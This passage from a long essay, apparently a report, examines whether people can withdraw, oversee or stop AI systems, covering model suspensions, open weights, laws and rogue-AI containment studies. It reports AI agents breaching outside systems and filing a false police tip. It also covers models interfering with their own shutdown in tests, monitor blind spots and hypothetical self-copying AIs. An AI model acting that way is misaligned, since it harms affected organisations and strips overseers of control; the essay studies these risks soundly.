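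The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone. It announced this the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

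This is good evidence that a government can take a leading AI model away from the public within a day. The Commerce Department used its existing export controls, though Congress is considering bills that would create new powers to stop dangerous models. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

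Skipping the review avoided a possible delay, and even a few days could matter against a fast-moving machine. It also gave fewer people a chance to spot a mistake. Wrongly suspending a model inconveniences its users and costs its developer some money, so speed may be worth the risk as long as the government can reverse the order as easily as it did here.

The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and could cut off its users centrally. Anthropic is an American company with much to lose by defying the US government. As far as anyone has reported, the models did nothing to resist. People could still use older models or those of other companies. Anthropic also kept the models, so it could restore access quickly. The episode was therefore a suspension of access rather than a full shutdown, since the order's terms would have let the company's American staff go on using both models.

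Withdrawing a model takes longer when people have built it into their work. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose because it wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then gave all federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. According to CSIS, the Pentagon could not easily switch because Maven runs on classified networks, Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on them, and connecting another model takes a lot of work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the department had depended on one AI vendor and would never do so again.

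The Pentagon had a strong motive and the authority to remove Claude, and several of Anthropic's competitors were willing to provide a replacement, but the Pentagon still needed months to remove it. If people relied on a superintelligence for hospitals, power grids and defence, and nothing else could do the same work, they could face the same delay in all three at once.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

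Users can also make it hard to withdraw a system. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were angry, some because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer tone or had built their work around it, and others because they thought of it as a friend. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying customers, which the company did within days. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

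OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o, more carefully this time. On 29 January 2026 it announced in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* that it would remove the model on 13 February, and it did. It said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure slightly understates people's attachment to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000.

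The first withdrawal failed even though OpenAI had complete technical control. No resistance or plea from GPT-4o was needed, because its users objected on their own behalf and the company wanted to keep them as customers. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, many people hesitated to switch off a robot only after it begged them not to. GPT-4o's users objected without such prompting, after months of conversations with it.

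OpenAI gave in to complaints about GPT-4o over a matter of taste. It would presumably have held firm if it had believed that the model was about to cause a disaster, and a company or government facing a real emergency would have much better reasons to ignore complaints. But people may not agree that there is an emergency. If a trusted machine recommended that humanity stop having children, some of its users would want to shut it down for that, while others would see the shutdown as an attempt to silence the best adviser they had ever had.

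The second withdrawal succeeded about six months after the first. By then most users had moved to newer models, which many of them liked better, so few had to give up anything they valued. Developers can usually retire an old model because they have a new one to offer. People who depended on the most capable machine in existence would have no such replacement unless someone had deliberately kept a reasonable alternative running.

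### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw these models because they ran them on computers they controlled and let users reach them over the internet. This meant OpenAI could take GPT-4o away from hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. When a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without further permission. OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, two days before it first removed GPT-4o. If it had regretted that release, it could only have asked people to delete their copies.

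A developer can lose control of a model's weights without meaning to publish them. In early 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it on a public forum for anyone to download, as James Vincent reported in The Verge. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on people's own machines.

The June order would have achieved much less against a model like this. The Commerce Department could have ordered a company to stop distributing the weights, and large computing firms might have agreed not to run them, but everyone else who already had a copy could have kept using it, including people outside American jurisdiction. Even a safety improvement is hard to deliver, because users of an open model can keep the old version. Anthropic, by contrast, could add safeguards to its models and then give everyone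 the improved versions at once.

Open weights have advantages for people who want to refuse a machine. Outside researchers can study the model, people depend less on one company's system, and a second model that people run themselves might help them check a superintelligence's advice. But published weights can't be recalled, so anyone who wants to keep that option has to decide before releasing them. A superintelligence that copied its own weights to other people's computers would put its developers in a similar position. Stopping it would require shutting down copies around the world, and one company's decision would not be enough.

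### Agents whose actions came to light late

In the cases described so far, people knew what the system had produced or knew that they wanted to withdraw it. In 2026, however, several AI agents acted on outside systems without their developers' permission, and the affected organisations sometimes did not find out until long afterwards.

In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to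 detect and report this, as Fortune described in October, and the police also called that delay unacceptable.

OpenAI was also slow to publish. Fortune also reported that by 16 October the company had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. A company may need some of that time to establish what happened, and publishing details too early can expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Neither reason justifies making the affected organisation wait months, since a company can warn it privately.

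These delays are a modern version of Wiener's problem. He worried that people would understand a fast machine's actions only after it had finished. In Australia, the people responsible for the system were in that position for a whole season. They could not have overridden the agent or asked OpenAI to stop it, because they did not know there was anything to object to. The effects in both cases were small, so the delays did limited damage, but they would have done far more if the agent had started something that grew worse with time.

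OpenAI changed its procedures after another incident, in which its agents worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning as they work and alerts staff when one appears to be doing something dangerous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, and that it eventually wants the most serious problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

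The most important part of the rule is that half an hour of uncertainty is enough to stop the agent. Without this provision, an agent might keep running while staff argued about whether the alarm was real. The rule puts a responder in a much easier position than Petrov, who had to choose between two dangerous mistakes. Pausing an agent that was doing nothing wrong usually loses only some work, so the rule makes the less harmful mistake the default.

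The rule limits only part of the delay, the time between an alarm and a pause. It does not require OpenAI to tell a government within 30 minutes that an agent has been in its systems. The half-hour also begins only if the monitor raises an alarm, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may miss a plan that the agent does not write down.

Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks to test its own monitor, and ran the monitor on them ten times. It caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. The monitor might do better against ordinary misbehaviour than against these specially designed attacks. But if half of an agent's dangerous actions went unnoticed, the average delay would depend mostly on those actions, and a rule about alarms would not shorten it.

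Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule. If the monitor raised 100 alarms a week and only one was real, responders who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time, and busy people can slip into doing almost that. OpenAI's rule helps by requiring a deliberate decision to dismiss an alarm, but the company would still need to check whether its staff were making that decision carefully. The reviewers in the Maven case had a similar problem, because they also had to find a rare mistake in a long series of outputs.

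Half an hour may also be too long, because a superintelligence might need only minutes to do serious harm. If an agent needs a day, people have plenty of time to act after an alarm, and the extra day of warning before the Hugging Face breach would have been ample. Automatic shutdown, which OpenAI is aiming for, would allow a faster response, but people would have to trust another machine to trigger it at the right time. It also wouldn't help if a superintelligence had made sure that pausing one copy achieved nothing.

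### What carries over to a superintelligence

None of these systems was close to superintelligent, and most belonged to companies that cooperated once somebody decided to stop the system. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes. There is little reason to expect an organisation that takes two months to notice a false tip from a small model to notice a superintelligence's hidden plan any faster. If users can persuade a company to restore a model because they miss its tone, a machine that can out-argue champion debaters could probably find supporters too.

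This reasoning has limits, because people might take far more care with a machine they knew to be dangerous. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the 2026 incidents, and OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule. The Soviet Union added another satellite after Petrov's false alarm. People learn from failures if they survive them and find out what went wrong. The Minab case is less encouraging, since the public still doesn't have the Pentagon's explanation.

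The successful withdrawals show that an owner who controls the copies of a model and is willing to stop it can do so by ordinary means. A company or government that could not do even this would have no chance against a superintelligence. But there are too few successes to establish a low failure rate, even for present systems. If such withdrawals failed 30% of the time, two in a row would still succeed about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The successes are also almost no evidence of what would happen if an owner refused to cooperate, perhaps because the machine had convinced them that its recommendation was right. People cannot count on the system to cooperate either, since some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests.

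No one in these cases had to reject a moral argument. Petrov doubted a claim about missiles and learned within half an hour that he was right, but people who refused a machine's advice to end human births might never learn whether they were right.

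## Laws and official promises: who may disregard or stop an AI system

Petrov disregarded his computer at his own risk. A law can protect people in his position by giving them the right to disregard a machine's output and requiring its builders to provide a way to do so. The European Union has passed such a law, but the relevant part does not apply yet, and the United States has only proposals.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

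The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Apart from bans, its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. According to the National Law Review, these systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official wording. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

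- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter because a machine that stopped could still leave other equipment running, as in the construction example from Soares and colleagues. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by picking a face out of a crowd, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

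The organisation using the system also has a duty to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains. An organisation can easily grant this authority on paper but withhold it in practice. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide for companies, warns that people will not use an override if they have to go through a second team to reach it.

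None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), which says the delay gives a committee time to write technical standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole part of the Act containing Article 14.

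Even once Article 14 applies, it will cover a superintelligence only in some of its uses. If the machine ran a power grid, the grid's operators would need a way to stop it. If it was a general adviser that told people not to have children, the advice alone would not make it high-risk. The Act also exempts military systems, so it would not cover Maven. It largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, although a dangerous machine might do harm at that stage. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.

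The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. This is closer to a power to stop a superintelligence, though the Commission holds it rather than the people using the machine.

### American proposals

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million, a developer would have had to make sure it could promptly halt the training, the model and any modified versions under its control. Developers would not have had to stop copies held by others, which would have been impossible with open weights. They would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

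Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability in an emergency, such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million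 a day for defying an order. A company that defied an order for a year would owe at most $7.3 billion, which might not deter one that expected to own the first superintelligence.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that followed or took their present form by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

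| Proposal | What the government could block | Limits and standards |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Any advanced model released without approval | Independent organisations check models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

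The SAFE AI Act, a bill, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, which would close the gap in the EU's law. Officials could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

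A government with these powers could still struggle to use them against a recommendation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, such a risk meant harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If a machine sterilised people against their will, the harm would probably meet that definition. But if everyone took a machine's advice and stopped having children, nobody would be killed or injured and no property would be damaged, even though humanity would die out.

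None of these proposals is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). California may act first. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced bills that would require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily halt work on self-improving AI (KTVU, 2026, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*).

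The government used existing export controls for its June order against Anthropic, but these only regulate who may have access to a technology and do not require a developer to build an off switch.

### What the United States and China have said

A superintelligence could come from either the United States or China, so one country's right to stop its own systems would not protect it from the other country's systems. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI three times in 2026. The first talks, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

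There is little written record of the later talks, and most of it is Chinese. In its summary of the September summit in Washington, China said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In its account of the November meeting in Shenzhen, China said they should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Each text is China's account of a conversation, not an agreement that both countries signed.

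On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

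Spoken promises can still be useful because each side can hold the other to them. The two governments also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Bessent's version promises very little. Human involvement did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab. The promise also covers only military decisions, so neither government would break it by following a machine's advice on population or handing civilian government over to a machine.

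### Limits on how capable a machine may become

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

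Their reason applies even to a benevolent machine like Metzinger's. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. A benevolent machine could therefore be too capable to build. If the limits kept a machine's reasoning simple enough for human experts to follow, the experts could check an argument for extinction instead of having to trust it.

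It is less clear how anyone would measure the limit. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten probability would score 10, and a better model would score lower. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that even quite small models were already better at this task than people. Companies could use perplexity to compare models, but they would need something else to decide how far a model was ahead of people in judgement or persuasion.

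In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, though he offered to collaborate. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) was more dismissive, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, since it would have a strong incentive to approve them. An outside body with the power to refuse approval would make the limits more credible.

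The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are more concrete than OpenAI's proposal, but they bind only Anthropic, which could reverse them.

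### A treaty against building the machine

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, want governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligent machine until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out their draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The halt might last for decades.

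The treaty would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs of more than 10²². The maximum is low enough that OpenAI used about five times as many operations to train the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only a week to reach 10²².

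The treaty would also ban some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They propose it because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After a little over four years, the same work would need a hundredth of the computation, and a group with 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what had once taken it two years. To detect banned research, governments would interview the researchers with the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands of people, and protect whistleblowers. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, they would use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to other ways of disrupting the project.

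Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign. Trump has since rejected global AI regulation, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, which supports their view (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Scher and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and think leaders would go further if they understood the danger. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

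Another objection is that the treaty would give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because control of an obedient superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. That is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a machine that might never exist.

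Critics could also say the treaty is too weak. It would leave most AI chips in place, so a country that broke the rules openly might succeed before others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time such a country would need to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise.

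Timing is a bigger problem. The draft restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models, which makes sense only if none of those models is already dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive. If Amodei is right to worry that AI may soon improve itself without human involvement, the milder treaty could be out of date before anyone signs it.

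The treaty would also not settle what to do about a benevolent machine. Governments could lift the restrictions once experts agreed on how to align a superintelligence and had a record of solving such problems. Metzinger's machine is assumed to meet those conditions. Its makers would have waited until it was safe to build, and it would then tell them that humanity should end, although they would have had decades to decide how to respond.

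### Whether people can do the overseeing

Most of these rules assume that people with the right to overrule a machine will know when to use it. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded from the research that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that such policies do harm, because a government can use an overseer's presence to justify a faulty algorithm and then blame the overseer when it fails.

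Green's first point is supported by the experiments in which people followed a machine that was guessing. humanxai (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, has made a similar criticism of Article 14, based on automation bias and the limits of human attention. Article 14 does require that overseers be made aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since the students who noticed that their adviser was often wrong still followed it.

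Two replies to Green are stronger. First, overseers improve when they learn which advice was wrong, as other students in the same experiments did, so a law could require regular feedback. This would help with credit scores or medical images, but not with advice about extinction. Second, people can stop a machine without judging its output correctly, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms allows.

Green's evidence also comes largely from officials who make many similar decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Whether to follow a recommendation to end human reproduction would be a single decision that the whole world would argue about. People would be much less likely to approve the recommendation out of habit, but the question would be harder and the adviser more persuasive.

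Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its overseers could do their job. The public would be able to review the case before the agency went ahead. Nobody could produce that evidence for a superintelligence, because testing whether people can oversee one would require building it. A government that followed Green's rule would therefore have to refuse to use the machine, which is close to what the draft treaty would require for other reasons.

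### Whom the law can bind

Couples don't need an AI law to ignore a machine's advice about having children. Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights already protects the right to marry and found a family, and a European government that tried to enforce the advice would have to defend itself in court. This protection is useful if people carry out the machine's plan, because officials and companies can be sued, fined or imprisoned.

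A machine cannot be punished in any of these ways, and it has no legal duty to respect a refusal. When a government orders a shutdown, the order goes to a company, whose managers tell engineers to stop the machine. The order fails if the managers refuse, if the engineers no longer have control, or if copies of the machine are running in a country where the government has no authority. A fine of $20 million a day gives managers a reason to obey but does not help engineers regain control.

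Legislatures can also change the law. The EU postponed most of Article 14 for ordinary administrative reasons less than a week before it was due to apply. A superintelligence with a long record of good advice could argue openly that the remaining restrictions cause deaths by slowing its work, and legislators could repeal them if they believed this argument.

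## Feasibility studies and crisis exercises: stopping a system that has spread

A government can fine a company for failing to stop its machine, but someone must still be able to stop it. How hard that is depends mainly on where the machine is running and who controls the computers. Nobody has had to stop an AI that had spread around the world, so researchers rely on engineering estimates and simulated crises.

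### From one building to many

A machine is easiest to stop when it runs in a few known data centres whose operators want to help. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and specialised chips do arithmetic on them to produce each output. If the operators cut the power, the arithmetic stops and the machine can do nothing. The numbers remain on the disks, so the operators can restart the machine later or erase it. If they leave the power on but disconnect the building from outside networks, the machine keeps running but cannot send instructions to computers elsewhere. This containment lasts as long as nobody inside agrees to reconnect the machine.

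Cloud companies can also cut off a machine that runs on computers they rent out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and considers this one ready to use because cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts. But a customer can move to a company in a less strict country, and cloud companies can't switch off computers that people own themselves.

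A company can shut off a model that runs in many places if it controls access to all of them. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out, yet in June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models within a day because it could give the order everywhere at once. Stopping a system is harder when there is, as Axios puts it, "no single plug to pull", because copies are running on computers whose owners don't know about them or won't cooperate.

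People would then have to find every copy, and a nearly complete search might gain them very little time. Suppose that 10,000 copies are running, people remove 99% of them, and the rest double in number every day. The remaining 100 would grow back to 10,000 in less than a week. Removing 99.9% would gain only about three more days. The doubling time is invented, and a large model would spread more slowly because it could run only on sufficiently powerful computers, but people would still have to keep searching until they found the last copy.

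Speed therefore matters most at the beginning, while the machine is still in one place. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. People could lose the chance to stop the machine before it spreads while they argue about whether they have an emergency.

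### What the United States could try alone

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do about an AI that has spread around the world or is about to. The study, published by the American research organisation RAND, assumes that somebody has already established that the AI poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It is therefore about whether people who recognise the danger and want to stop it have the means to do so.

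Vermeer looked for measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly without other countries' agreement. Three seemed worth examining: nuclear explosions that damage electronics, a shutdown of the internet, and AI programs that attack the machine.

The study does not assess attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, or local measures such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network. Vermeer also excluded high-powered microwave weapons and physical strikes on power and computing infrastructure, because they would be hard to scale up to the whole world. Vermeer thinks some of the omitted measures are probably critical, so a poor result for the three measures the study does assess would not show that people were helpless.

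### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. This part peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, which could be enough to destroy small electronic components. Beyond a certain point, a more powerful bomb hardly raises the peak.

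The field generally reaches that strength on the ground only if the bomb explodes less than 100 kilometres up. A single burst might then affect more than a million square kilometres, but over most of that area the field would be less than half its peak strength. It would exceed 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations.

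The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it, a country would need

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations,

and to cover all of it, 1,500. It could not set them all off at once, because each explosion ionises the atmosphere, which then needs time to recover before the next pulse can work properly. Nobody knows how much time.

Buildings also protect the electronics inside them. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to about a tenth, so the 500 volts in the example would become 50. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but it is still significant. Large data centres, the most obvious targets, might survive for this reason, and the only way to find out would be to set off a pulse. The power grid could suffer more, because long lines pick up more energy. Losing the grid might cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also cut off electricity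 to the people fighting it. If the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, those people would be worse off than before.

The operation would look like the start of a nuclear war to other governments, and they might respond with their own weapons before seeing the result. A machine whose goal was human extinction could try to provoke such an exchange. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a whole region would be better where people can identify specific targets.

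### Shutting down the internet

An AI could use the internet to copy itself and to coordinate the copies. The internet consists of many separate networks, each of which announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. Automatic systems might also reverse the change, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

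The domain name system, which translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use, looks easier to disable. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the system's records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. The AI could also store the numerical addresses it needed, and Vermeer notes that a clever machine may not have the problem that the system solves for people.

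People could also cut the physical connections. Undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and a few large exchange points, where networks connect to one another, carry a disproportionate share of the traffic on the internet's international backbone. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Some traffic would continue, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 cables in use or planned, as well as satellites, connections within countries, and private networks that bypass the public exchanges. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement.

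Damage that slowed the internet would do much more to prevent an AI from making new copies of itself than to stop existing copies from working together. Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte. Sending a copy over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second would take about 22 hours. If the connection were a thousand times slower, sending the copy would take two and a half years, but a message of 1,000 characters would still arrive in less than a tenth of a second.

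None of these methods would destroy the copies. People would have to find and remove them, and organise the search without the internet. They would also have to do without many of the payment systems, emergency services and industrial controls that now depend on it.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release AI programs designed to fight the machine. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving little for the machine. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would look for copies of the machine and delete them.

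A hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres, while the machine might have to steal capacity from scattered devices. Partly for this reason, Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative.

The hunter would be dangerous too, because it would be a second program able to break into computers and resist removal. People could build in an off switch, but the machine might find it and use it. They could restrict the hunter's actions, but it might then lose to an unrestricted opponent. Vermeer suspects that no hunter could be both powerful enough to win and safe enough to control. If the machine were a superintelligence, the hunter might have to be nearly as capable, and people would have to trust it for the same sort of reasons they had once trusted the machine.

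The options could also interfere with each other. A hunter needs the internet to reach the machine's copies, so shutting down the internet early would trap the hunter as well. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit whatever remained, with nuclear pulses as the last resort.

Vermeer, who derived the area and the number of detonations from a chart in an earlier technical report, calls the analysis preliminary. An error in those figures would matter less than the requirement that one country act alone. Other governments might not retaliate against a plan they had agreed to, and they could order their own backbone companies to disconnect. Vermeer therefore recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, and argues that the lack of good remedies makes prevention more important.

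### An attack with no known author

Another RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), examined how officials might decide what to do. Its researchers ran the same simulated crisis four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former American officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

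The crisis began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. The participants had to decide whom to suspect, how to respond, and how to prevent further attacks. The game then moved forward a week, and the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. By then the agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate or reveal any motive.

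In every session, participants first wanted to know who had attacked them, because the answer determined what they should do about China. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter it quickly from acting elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

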